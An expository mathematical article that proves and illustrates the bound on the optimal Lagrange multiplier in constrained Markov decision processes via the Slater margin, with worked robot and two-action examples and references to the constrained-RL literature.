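# Bounding the optimal Lagrange multiplier by the strict-feasibility margin in constrained Markov decision processes

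## What are the constrained problem, its multiplier and a strictly feasible policy?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an uncertain environment. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a next state. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent also collects a second quantity, whose expected total must be at least a set minimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, list applications in electric grids, networking, robotics and finance.

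A common way to solve a constrained Markov decision process is to weight the constraint by a Lagrange multiplier and search for the optimal multiplier and policy together. If some policy exceeds the constraint's lower bound by a positive margin, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up compared with the constrained optimum, divided by that margin.

### The constrained problem

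A finite discounted CMDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a distribution ρ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (1 excluded). Every state-action pair carries a reward r(s, a) and a utility g(s, a), both between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its two returns are

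V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

V_g(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t g(s_t, a_t) ]

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the expectation covers the random start, the random actions and the random transitions. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), so both returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Given a threshold b in the same range, the constrained problem is

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ b,

and V* denotes the highest reward return that a policy satisfying the constraint can reach. This is the formulation of Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

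Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average battery charge at one half or more. It leaves the depot in the same condition each morning, so there is only one state. Each day it takes one of two rounds. The long round delivers all of the day's parcels (reward 1) at an average charge of 0.2, and the short round delivers 70% of them (reward 0.7) at an average charge of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, a constant daily amount x has a discounted total of 10x, so an average charge of one half corresponds to b = 5. Taking the long round every day gives V_r = 10 and V_g = 2, which violates the constraint. Taking the short round every day gives V_r = 7 and V_g = 8, which satisfies the constraint but keeps more charge than it requires. Choosing between the rounds with a fair coin each morning gives V_r = 8.5 and V_g = 5. No policy that satisfies the constraint does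 better, so V* = 8.5.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that both properties can fail once a constraint is added. The only useful choice in that example is the probability of staying in the left-hand state. If the process starts in that state with probability β > 1/2, the best choice of this probability is (2β−1)/β. The optimal policy therefore randomises and depends on the starting distribution ρ, which is why ρ is part of the problem's definition.

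### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective at a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of utility:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (V_g(π) − b).

For a fixed λ this is simply the return of the combined reward r + λg, minus the constant λb. Maximising it over policies is therefore an ordinary, unconstrained MDP. The value of that maximum is the dual function,

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

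Every value of D is an upper bound on V*. If a policy π satisfies the constraint, V_g(π) − b is nonnegative, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward return, and the maximum over all policies is at least as large. D is also convex, since each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ and D is the maximum of those lines. An optimal multiplier λ* minimizes D and so gives the tightest upper bound.

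For the robot, the long round gives the line 10 − 3λ and the short round gives 7 + 3λ; mixtures of the two lie in between. D falls along the first line until the two cross at λ = 0.5, then rises along the second. Its minimum is therefore at λ* = 0.5, where D(λ*) = 8.5 = V*.

The multiplier λ* = 0.5 means that, at the optimum, one unit of discounted charge is worth half a unit of discounted parcels. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 lets the robot take the long round on two days out of three instead of one out of two, which raises its reward return by 0.5, from 8.5 to 9. Economists call such a number a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the optimal value would improve if the constraint were relaxed. It depends on the units, so if the robot's owner records charge in percent rather than as a fraction, λ* drops to 0.005.

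Knowing λ* is not always enough to determine the optimal policy. The long round maximises the robot's Lagrangian when the multiplier is below 0.5, and the short round does when it is above 0.5. At λ* = 0.5, both rounds and every mixture of them tie at 8.5, but only the even mixture solves the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that an MDP with the combined reward r + λ*g always has a deterministic maximiser, which cannot solve the CMDP when every deterministic policy is suboptimal there.

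### Strict feasibility

The Slater condition, borrowed from convex optimisation, requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. Precisely, there must be a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0 with

V_g(π̄) ≥ b + ξ.

Such a π̄ is called a Slater policy, and ξ is its margin. If the robot always takes the short round, its policy has V_g = 8. The threshold is 5, so the margin is 3.

A problem that has one Slater policy usually has many, with different margins. If the robot takes the short round with probability p, its utility return is 2 + 6p, so every p above one half qualifies, with margin 6p − 3. The reward return, 10 − 3p, falls as the margin grows. The margin of a CMDP is therefore ambiguous unless the policy is specified. The largest possible margin is the highest V_g that any policy reaches, minus b, and finding it again means solving an ordinary MDP, with g as the reward.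 If this largest margin is zero, the constraint can hold only with equality, and the Slater condition fails.

Ding and colleagues call the condition mild in practice, because a designer usually knows some cautious policy that easily meets the requirement. For example, *LOLLA* (2026) uses a CMDP to choose transmission settings on a radio link, with a target for the rate of failed data blocks as the constraint. Its Slater policy always picks the lowest coding scheme, which is the slowest and most robust. Knowing that a policy is strictly feasible does not give the value of ξ, so one still has to compute or estimate V_g(π̄).

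### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Both returns are linear in the probability p when there is only one state, as in the robot's case. With several states, they are not linear in the policy's probabilities, because the probability of reaching a later state multiplies the probability of what the agent does there. Ding and colleagues give a small example with two decision states. Discounting aside, its reward return is the probability of going right in the first state times the probability of going up in the second.

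A policy can be described by softmax parameters, real numbers that an exponential formula turns into action probabilities. In one instance, two parameter settings have reward returns of 9/16 and 1/16, which average 5/16, but the setting halfway between them has a return of only 4/16. A concave function's value at the midpoint is never below the average, so the objective is not concave in these parameters. In another instance, two settings both have a utility return above 0.9, but their midpoint has 0.75. With b = 0.9, both settings are permitted and their midpoint is not, so the permitted set is not convex. The usual theorems about Lagrange multipliers therefore do not apply in these parameters.

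A change of coordinates removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the agent is in state s and takes action a:

q(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Writing out the expectation in V_r(π) and exchanging the order of the sums gives

V_r(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) r(s, a),

and the same steps with g give V_g(π) = Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) g(s, a). Both returns are linear in q. The coin-tossing robot has q = 5 for each round, which yields 5 · 1 + 5 · 0.7 = 8.5 parcels and 5 · 0.2 + 5 · 0.8 = 5 units of charge, as before.

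Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The discounted visits to a state must equal the visits from starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere:

Σ_a q(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′) for every state s.

These flow constraints are also linear, and any nonnegative q that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σ_{a′} q(s, a′), with actions chosen arbitrarily in states that the agent never visits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the same formula to show that for any policy, even one that depends on the full history, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same returns.

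The constrained problem thus becomes the linear program of maximising Σ q r over nonnegative q, subject to the flow constraints and Σ q g ≥ b. Averaging two occupancy measures corresponds to tossing a coin at the start and following one of two policies from then on, which averages both returns exactly. Averaging softmax parameters does not generally average the returns, which causes the dips in the example. Both descriptions define the same problem, with the same optimal value and multipliers. Theorems proved using occupancy measures therefore also hold for algorithms that work with policy parameters, provided that their policy class can represent every policy.

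### Strong duality

The dual function never falls below V*. Strong duality is the statement that it comes all the way down:

min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ) = V*.

The standard reference for finite CMDPs is Theorem 3.6 of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The quickest proof applies linear-programming duality to the program above, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead treats the program as convex and uses the Slater condition.

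Paternain and colleagues prove the result for compact, possibly continuous sets of states and actions, with bounded rewards and a Slater policy. They look at the best reward return as a function of how far the threshold moves,

v(τ) = the maximum of V_r(π) over policies with V_g(π) ≥ b + τ.

Taking a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy that meets the weighted average of the thresholds and earns the same weighted average of the rewards. The optimal reward v is therefore a concave function of the threshold, which together with the Slater condition implies that D(λ*) = V*.

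In a finite CMDP, linear-programming duality requires only a feasible policy, which need not be strictly feasible. The Slater condition still matters there because it keeps the set of optimal multipliers bounded. Strong duality can fail when the policy class is too narrow to represent every policy.

With strong duality in hand, the reading of λ* as a price follows in one line, which Ding and colleagues use in a later proof. Take any policy that meets the shifted threshold b + τ. Then

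V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π) + λ* (V_g(π) − b − τ) = L(π, λ*) − τλ* ≤ D(λ*) − τλ* = V* − τλ*.

The first step adds a nonnegative term, the next regroups, and the last two use the definition of D and strong duality. Since this holds for every such policy, v(τ) ≤ V* − τλ*. Tightening the constraint by τ therefore lowers the optimal reward by at least τλ*, and loosening it by τ raises the optimal reward by at most τλ*.

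For the robot, both are equalities when the threshold b is between 2 and 8. At b = 2, the long round alone satisfies the constraint, and loosening the constraint further gains nothing. The curve v has a kink there, so every value from 0 to 0.5 is an optimal multiplier. Because there can be more than one, λ* stands for *an* optimal multiplier, and a useful bound has to cover all of them.

### Notation in other papers

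From here on, γ means only the discount factor and ξ only the margin, but notation varies across papers. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) writes γ for the margin. This is unambiguous in its undiscounted setting but can mislead readers who compare its formulas with discounted ones. Paternain and colleagues use ξ for the threshold shift, written τ above, and *LOLLA* uses β for the discount factor.

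Both also multiply the occupancy measure by 1−γ so that it sums to one. When a paper also multiplies the returns and the threshold by 1−γ, the margin shrinks by that factor, so the robot's margin falls from 3 to 0.3. The robot's λ* remains 0.5 because reward and utility shrink by the same factor.

Many papers bound a cost from above instead of a utility from below. For example, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* requires a cost return V_c(π) of at most d, and its Slater policy satisfies V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. The Lagrangian is then V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d), with λ still nonnegative. Setting g = −c and b = −d converts one convention to the other.

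## Why does a strictly feasible policy bound the optimal multiplier?

A Slater policy exceeds the threshold by at least ξ, so its Lagrangian at multiplier λ is at least its reward return plus λξ. By strong duality, the largest Lagrangian of any policy at an optimal multiplier λ* is V*. The Slater policy's reward return plus λ*ξ is therefore at most V*. Hence λ* is at most the difference between V* and that return, divided by ξ, which is the reward-gap bound.

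### The lemma and its proof

Ding and colleagues state the bound as the second half of their Lemma 3, after strong duality. If π̄ is a Slater policy with margin ξ, every optimal multiplier satisfies

0 ≤ λ* ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The proof starts from an arbitrary multiplier λ ≥ 0:

D(λ) ≥ L(π̄, λ) = V_r(π̄) + λ (V_g(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λξ.

Now set λ = λ*. By strong duality D(λ*) equals V*, so

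V* ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ.

Subtracting V_r(π̄) from both sides and dividing by ξ completes the proof.

The inequality D(λ) ≥ L(π̄, λ) requires only that π̄ belong to the set of policies over which D takes its maximum. Replacing V_g(π̄) − b by ξ requires the Slater condition and λ ≥ 0, since multiplying by a negative λ would reverse the inequality. Dividing by ξ requires ξ > 0.

Strong duality is the only step in the argument that depends on the problem being a CMDP. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain it through the minimax theorem instead of linear programming. If the agent draws its policy at random before the first step, the Lagrangian for a fixed λ is linear in the probabilities of the draw, and the theorem lets us exchange the maximum over policies with the minimum over multipliers. A countably infinite state space requires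 a further condition, so they assume that all instantaneous costs have a common lower bound.

If strong duality fails but D still has a minimiser λ*, the rest of the proof gives

λ* ≤ (D(λ*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The bound is then looser by the duality gap divided by ξ, (D(λ*) − V*)/ξ, but still finite. *An approximate dual subgradient algorithm for multi-agent non-convex optimization* (2010) relies on this fact. It uses the Slater condition to bound the set of dual solutions of a non-convex problem, with values of the dual function in the numerator instead of the original problem's optimal value.

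The proof does not require the returns to be concave in the policy's parameters or the optimal policy to be unique. The Slater policy π̄ may earn very little reward, which only makes the numerator larger. The numerator is never negative, because π̄ satisfies the constraint and so V_r(π̄) ≤ V*. If it is zero, π̄ is optimal and the lemma gives λ* = 0, which means the agent loses no reward by meeting the constraint.

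The same inequality shows that an optimal multiplier exists. Under the Slater condition, D is continuous and lies above V_r(π̄) + λξ, which grows without limit as λ increases, so D attains its minimum at some finite λ ≥ 0. Without such a lower bound, a convex function on this half-line can keep decreasing towards a limit it never reaches, in which case it has no minimiser.

### Approximately optimal multipliers

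The inequality D(λ) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λξ holds for every nonnegative λ, optimal or not. Ding and colleagues use this to prove more than the lemma states. For any number a, let Λ_a be the set of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with D(λ) ≤ a, which is a sublevel set of the dual function. Every λ in Λ_a satisfies

λ ≤ (a − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

On a graph of D against λ, the Slater policy gives a straight line that starts at height V_r(π̄) and rises with slope ξ. D lies on or above this line. The line reaches height a at λ = (a − V_r(π̄))/ξ, so D is above a everywhere to the right of that point. The lemma is the case a = V*. Since D never falls below V*, the multipliers with D(λ) ≤ V* are exactly the optimal ones, so none of them exceeds (V* − V_r(π̄))/ξ.

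Taking a = V* + δ covers multipliers that are optimal up to an error of δ in the dual value. They satisfy

λ ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ + δ/ξ,

so the error can push a multiplier beyond the reward-gap bound by at most δ/ξ. With a margin of 0.01, a dual error of 0.1 already allows an excess of 10. *Descent With Approximate Multipliers is Enough* (2015) states the corresponding result for convex problems: under the Slater condition, the multipliers whose dual value is within δ of the optimum form a bounded set. A small dual error therefore does not by itself mean a small error in the multiplier. It does rule out arbitrarily large multipliers.

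The sublevel form is also useful when V* is unknown, as it normally is before the problem has a solution. Pick any multiplier λ₀ ≥ 0 and set a = D(λ₀). Since D(λ₀) ≥ V*, the set Λ_a contains all optimal multipliers, and so

λ* ≤ (D(λ₀) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

*Primal Recovery from Consensus-Based Dual Decomposition for Distributed Convex Optimization* (2015) recommends this looser bound for the same reason. The bound requires evaluating the dual function, and *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) warns that for a general convex problem this can be as hard as solving the original problem. In a CMDP, each evaluation means solving one ordinary MDP. The simplest choice is λ₀ = 0, for which D(0) is the best reward return without the constraint. For the delivery robot and its short round, this gives a bound of (10 − 7)/3 = 1, compared with 0.5 using V*.

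Chen and colleagues allow still cruder information. They minimise a cost subject to upper limits on other costs, and with one constraint their bound reads

λ* ≤ (C(π̄) − c̃) / ξ,

where C(π̄) is the Slater policy's cost and c̃ is any number not above the optimal cost. In terms of rewards, any upper bound on V* will do. The other two inputs tolerate errors in one direction as well: the inequality stays true if a lower bound replaces V_r(π̄), or if a smaller positive number replaces the margin. Replacing V* by the largest possible return and V_r(π̄) by zero gives the worst-case bound 1/((1−γ)ξ), which requires no knowledge of rewards beyond their range.

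### The bound as a slope

The second proof uses v(τ), the best reward return when the threshold rises from b to b + τ. Strong duality gave v(τ) ≤ V* − τλ* for every τ. The right-hand side is a line in τ with slope −λ*, which meets v at τ = 0 and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope is called a supergradient of v at 0.

The Slater policy meets the raised threshold b + ξ, so v(ξ) is at least V_r(π̄). Setting τ = ξ in the inequality therefore gives

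V_r(π̄) ≤ v(ξ) ≤ V* − ξλ*,

and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V* − v(ξ)) / ξ ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The middle expression is the average fall in the optimal reward per unit of threshold as the threshold rises from b to b + ξ. Because v is concave, each further unit increase in the threshold lowers the optimal reward by at least as much as the one before. The optimal multiplier at b therefore cannot exceed this average.

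This proof shows two reasons why the bound may be loose. First, if v bends between 0 and ξ, the average reward lost per unit of margin over that interval is higher than the rate at 0. Second, if π̄ earns less than the best policy with the same margin, V_r(π̄) is less than v(ξ). Replacing π̄ with a policy that earns v(ξ) removes the second source of slack, but the first depends on how far ξ is from zero.

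Dividing by ξ might suggest that a larger margin always gives a better bound. Among policies that earn the most reward for their margin, the opposite holds. Take two margins 0 < s < t. Since s is a weighted average of 0 and t, with weight s/t on t, concavity gives

v(s) ≥ (1 − s/t) V* + (s/t) v(t),

which rearranges to

(V* − v(s)) / s ≤ (V* − v(t)) / t.

As the margin shrinks, the reward gap shrinks at least in proportion, so the ratio of gap to margin falls or stays the same. This need not hold for an arbitrary Slater policy with a small margin, because its reward return may be far below v(s). In the worst-case bound, the numerator is fixed, so a larger margin always gives a tighter bound.

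The argument also runs in reverse, from the curve to the multiplier, and then it proves strong duality instead of assuming it. Paternain and colleagues take this step from a known result in perturbation theory, but it is short enough to write out. A concave function has a supporting line at every interior point of the interval on which it is finite. The Slater condition makes τ = 0 an interior point, since policies exist for every threshold up to b + ξ. So there is a number μ with

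v(τ) ≤ V* − τμ for every τ for which the raised threshold is attainable.

This μ cannot be negative, because loosening the constraint never lowers the best reward. Now take any policy π and set τ = V_g(π) − b, so that the raised threshold is exactly the utility return of π. Then

V_r(π) ≤ v(τ) ≤ V* − μ (V_g(π) − b),

which says that L(π, μ) ≤ V*. Since this holds for every policy, D(μ) ≤ V*. The dual function never falls below V*, so D(μ) = V* and μ is an optimal multiplier. Optimal multipliers and supergradients of v at 0 are therefore the same numbers with opposite signs.

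The connection between the two proofs becomes explicit once the policies in the definition of D are grouped by their utility return:

D(λ) = max over τ of [v(τ) + λτ].

The first proof keeps only the term τ = ξ in this maximum and replaces v(ξ) by its lower bound V_r(π̄), without using the shape of v. The slope argument uses that shape to explain when the inequality is tight.

### The exact set of optimal multipliers

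Each Slater policy gives an upper bound on λ*, and combining the bounds from all of them gives the largest optimal multiplier exactly. The derivation begins with a test for optimality. By strong duality, λ ≥ 0 is optimal exactly when D(λ) ≤ V*. Since D(λ) is the largest Lagrangian of any policy, this is the same as requiring

V_r(π) + λ (V_g(π) − b) ≤ V* for every policy π.

What this inequality demands of λ depends on whether π exceeds the threshold, meets it exactly or misses it. If V_g(π) = b, it reduces to V_r(π) ≤ V*, which is true for every feasible policy. If V_g(π) > b, dividing by the positive number V_g(π) − b gives

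λ ≤ (V* − V_r(π)) / (V_g(π) − b),

which is the reward-gap bound for π with its exact margin. If V_g(π) < b, dividing by b − V_g(π) gives a lower bound:

λ ≥ (V_r(π) − V*) / (b − V_g(π)).

The optimal multipliers are the nonnegative numbers that satisfy all of these inequalities, so they form a closed interval. Its upper end is

λ_max = the infimum of (V* − V_r(π)) / (V_g(π) − b) over all policies with V_g(π) > b.

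The smallest optimal multiplier is the supremum of (V_r(π) − V*) / (b − V_g(π)) over all policies π with V_g(π) < b, or zero if that supremum is negative or there are no such policies.

λ must be high enough that no policy gains by missing the threshold, and low enough that no policy gains by exceeding it. For the robot with b = 5, the long round earns 1.5 more than V* and misses the threshold by 3, which requires λ ≥ 0.5. The short round earns 1.5 less than V* and exceeds the threshold by 3, which requires λ ≤ 0.5, so λ must equal 0.5.

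In a finite CMDP, a deterministic policy attains the infimum. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the return of an ordinary MDP, so D(λ) is the maximum over the finitely many deterministic policies, and it is enough to check the optimality test on those. If any policy is strictly feasible, some deterministic policy is too, because maximising V_g alone is also an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution. Among the strictly feasible deterministic policies, the one with the smallest ratio makes the lemma an equality for λ_max.

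So no general bound that covers every optimal multiplier can improve on the lemma when the best Slater policy is available. The formula is less useful for finding that policy, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states and the ratio contains V*.

With infinitely many actions the infimum may not be attained. Consider a single state in which the agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1, with utility x, reward 1 − x² and a per-step threshold of one half. The best feasible choice is x = 1/2, with reward 3/4. A larger x is strictly feasible, and its ratio is

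(3/4 − (1 − x²)) / (x − 1/2) = x + 1/2.

The optimal multiplier is 1. The ratio approaches 1 as x falls towards one half, but every Slater policy gives a bound strictly greater than 1.

The ends of the interval also measure how fast v changes at 0. As τ decreases to zero, the quotient (V* − v(τ))/τ falls to λ_max, the rate at which the optimal reward drops when the threshold is raised slightly. The lower end is the rate at which the optimal reward grows when the threshold is lowered slightly. The two rates differ only if v has a kink at 0. In that case, the largest optimal multiplier can equal the lemma's bound, but every smaller one is strictly below it.

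The formula for λ_max shows that the Slater condition is both necessary and sufficient for a finite bound. If no policy exceeds the threshold, no inequality limits λ from above. Any number larger than an optimal multiplier is then also optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is either empty or unbounded.

### From convex optimisation to CMDPs

The Lagrangian methods behind the lemma date from the 1950s. Kuhn and Tucker proved that, under certain qualifications, solving a concave program reduces to finding a saddle point of its Lagrangian, which is a pair where the solution maximizes the Lagrangian given the multiplier and the multiplier minimizes it given the solution. *The Kuhn-Tucker Theorem in Concave Programming* proves the theorem under different qualifications. In *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming* (1958), Uzawa wrote the gradient method for approaching a saddle point as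 a system of difference equations and showed that the iterates converge to any given neighbourhood of a saddle point if the rate of change is small enough. The reward-gap bound adds to these results an explicit limit on the size of the multiplier.

Such a bound on the multipliers became important in the analysis of dual subgradient methods, which adjust the multipliers at each step according to the constraint violation. In *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods*, Nedić and Ozdaglar (2007) estimate how far the averaged solutions of such a method are from feasibility and optimality after a given number of steps. They rely on the Slater condition and the resulting bound on the dual solutions.

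Later papers credit a 2009 paper by the same two authors with the general lemma. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) states it in terms of level sets. For any chosen multiplier, the set of multipliers with an equal or better dual value is bounded. If the objective lies between −F and F and the margin is ε, the paper concludes that no optimal multiplier has norm above 2F/ε. The factor 2F, the width of the objective's range, has the same role as 1/(1−γ) in the worst-case bound for CMDPs.

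*On distributed convex optimization under inequality and equality constraints* (2010) writes out the dependence on the Slater point. For a cost f, a dual function q, a Slater point x̄ with smallest margin m and any chosen multiplier μ̃, every multiplier μ with q(μ) ≥ q(μ̃) satisfies

‖μ‖ ≤ (f(x̄) − q(μ̃)) / m.

Substituting f = −V_r and q = −D turns this into the sublevel bound above, with a = D(μ̃). *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* cites a textbook lemma in a slightly different form: if each optimal multiplier is multiplied by the Slater point's margin in its constraint, the sum of these products is at most the gap in the objective. With a single constraint, this is λ*(V_g(π̄) − b) ≤ V* − V_r(π̄), which is the last line of the proof before dividing by the margin.

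Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) state the lemma for episodic CMDPs, where returns are undiscounted sums over H steps, as Lemma 1 of *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*. They write γ for the margin. Chen and colleagues gave their version for discounted costs a year later.

Ding and colleagues credit section 8.5 of Beck's 2017 textbook, on constrained convex optimisation, for the discounted Lemma 3. The CMDP is not convex in the policy, but this affects only the justification of strong duality, and the rest of the convex argument carries over unchanged.

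## How close is the bound to the true multiplier?

Depending on the Slater policy, the reward-gap bound can equal the optimal multiplier or exceed it by any factor. The worst-case bound is even looser in most problems because it uses only the margin and the reward range. A problem with one state and two actions shows both effects.

### A two-action example

We multiply all returns by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always takes the same action then has returns equal to that action's reward and utility. Action A has reward 1 and utility 0, action B has reward 0 and utility 0.5, and the threshold is 0.4.

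If the agent takes B with probability p at every step, its returns are V_r = 1 − p and V_g = 0.5p. The constraint requires p ≥ 0.8. Since the reward falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 0.8, which gives V* = 0.2. The dual function is the higher of two lines, one for each action:

D(λ) = max(1 − 0.4λ, 0.1λ).

The lines cross at λ = 2, where D equals 0.2. This is the only minimiser, so λ* = 2.

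The policy that always takes B is a Slater policy with margin 0.1 and reward return 0. The reward-gap bound is (0.2 − 0)/0.1 = 2, which equals the true multiplier. The worst-case bound is 1/0.1 = 10, which is five times too large. In these units, the worst-case bound is always 1/(V* − V_r(π̄)) times the reward-gap bound, so it is loosest relative to the reward-gap bound when the Slater policy earns almost as much as the optimal policy.

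Raising the threshold towards 0.5 makes the difference as large as we like:

| Threshold | Probability of B | V* | Margin of B | λ* | Reward-gap bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.499 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

For any threshold b between 0 and 0.5, V* is 1 − 2b and the margin of B is 0.5 − b, so the reward gap is always twice the margin. Moving all of the probability from A to B costs 1 unit of reward and gains 0.5 units of utility, wherever the threshold lies between the two, so the price of a unit of utility stays at 2. A small margin alone therefore does not imply a large multiplier. (At a threshold of exactly 0.5, no policy is strictly feasible and the lemma no longer applies.)

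### A multiplier close to the worst case

Now return to the threshold of 0.4 and raise the utility of A from 0 to 0.39, leaving everything else as it was. Action A misses the threshold by only 0.01, and the agent has to take B with probability 1/11 to make up the difference. This gives V* = 10/11, or about 0.91. The dual function becomes

D(λ) = max(1 − 0.01λ, 0.1λ),

and the lines cross at λ* = 1/0.11, about 9.1. The margin of B is still 0.1, so the worst-case bound is still 10. The reward-gap bound is (10/11)/0.1, which again equals λ*.

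In both versions, moving from A to B reduces the reward by its whole range. The move gains 0.5 units of utility in the first version but only 0.11 in the second, so the second loses much more reward per unit of utility gained.

The same construction works at any margin. Let A miss the threshold by s and let B exceed it by ξ, with rewards 1 and 0 as before. Then

λ* = 1/(ξ + s),

which approaches 1/ξ as s shrinks. With ξ = 0.01 and s = 0.001, for example, λ* is about 91 and the worst-case bound is 100. If s = 0, action A is itself optimal, every number from 0 to 1/ξ is an optimal multiplier, and the largest of them equals the worst-case bound. No bound that uses only the margin and the reward range can therefore improve on 1/ξ. It would not help to know that ξ is the largest margin that any policy has, because B already has the highest utility in these examples.

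The lemma can be rearranged as V* − V_r(π̄) ≥ λ*ξ, so λ* can be close to 1/ξ only if every policy with margin ξ has a reward value below V* by nearly the whole range of the reward. In the first example, B has a margin of 0.001 and its value is only 0.002 below V*, so λ* is at most 2.

### A poor Slater policy

The reward-gap bound is exact in these examples because B is the right policy to put into it. Add a third action C to the first example, with reward 0 and utility 0.45. Like B, it earns nothing, but it provides less utility, so it does not change the optimum: V* is still 0.2 and λ* is still 2. Always taking C is strictly feasible, with margin 0.05. As the Slater policy it gives

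(0.2 − 0)/0.05 = 4,

twice the true multiplier.

The agent can get the same margin of 0.05 by taking B with probability 0.9 and A otherwise. That policy earns 0.1, so its bound is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.05 = 2. The bound from C is larger only because C earns 0.1 less reward at the same margin.

The bound can exceed λ* by any amount. If C had utility 0.401, its margin would be 0.001 and its bound would be 200, while λ* would still be 2. So a cautious policy that happens to be known can give a valid but nearly useless bound, even when V* is known exactly.

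### Why papers use the worst-case form

An algorithm usually needs a bound on λ* before it starts, when V* is still unknown. The worst-case form does not require V*, but it has the slack shown in the table above. It also suits theorems that must hold for every problem with a given margin, and the second example shows that the dependence on 1/ξ is unavoidable in such theorems.

Slack in the bound can make a guarantee much weaker than necessary. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, study learning from a fixed dataset and assume that the margin is known. They let the multiplier range up to 1 + 1/ξ, and the number of samples their guarantee requires grows as 1/ξ², up to logarithmic factors. Lowering the margin from 0.1 to 0.001 raises that number by a factor of 10,000, even though the same change leaves λ* at 2 in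 the first example.

If the transition probabilities are known, we can compute a tighter bound without knowing V*. As in the previous section, we can replace V* with D(λ₀) for any chosen λ₀. The simplest choice, λ₀ = 0, does not help here because D(0) = 1, the reward of always taking A, so the bound from B is again 1/ξ.

A positive λ₀ can do much better. Solve the ordinary MDP with reward r + λ₀g, and suppose that the solution π₀ is strictly feasible. Using π₀ as the Slater policy, with its exact margin, gives

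λ* ≤ (D(λ₀) − V_r(π₀)) / (V_g(π₀) − b) = λ₀,

because D(λ₀) is by definition V_r(π₀) + λ₀(V_g(π₀) − b). In the first example, λ₀ = 3 makes B the better action at all three thresholds, so solving a single MDP proves that λ* ≤ 3.

If π₀ is not strictly feasible, λ₀ is either too small or an optimal multiplier, and one can double it and try again. When the search stops after at least one doubling, the final λ₀ is at most twice the largest optimal multiplier. At threshold 0.499, a search that starts from λ₀ = 1 stops at 2 or 4, depending on how it breaks the tie between actions at λ₀ = 2, whereas the worst-case bound is 1,000. The method requires solving each intermediate MDP exactly, which an algorithm cannot do while it is still learning the transition probabilities.

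### Converting between units

The worst-case bound appears in the literature as 1/((1−γ)ξ), H/ξ and 1/ξ. All three are the largest possible reward return divided by the margin.

*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary discounted returns, as Ding and colleagues do, and bounds the multiplier by 1/((1−γ)ξ). Hong and Tewari multiply returns by 1−γ, as in the examples above, and obtain 1/ξ. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds up undiscounted rewards over H steps and restricts the multiplier to at most 2H/ξ, twice the worst-case bound for episodes.

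For the first example, with γ = 0.9 or with episodes of 20 steps, the numbers are as follows:

| Returns | Largest return | Threshold | Margin of B | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10/1 = 10 |
| Episodes, H = 20 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 20/2 = 10 |

The multiplier is 2 in every row, because reward and utility change by the same factor.

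The factor 1/(1−γ) makes the bound grow as γ increases if the margin is a fixed amount of total discounted utility. But when a policy clears the threshold by a fixed amount per step, its discounted margin grows by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

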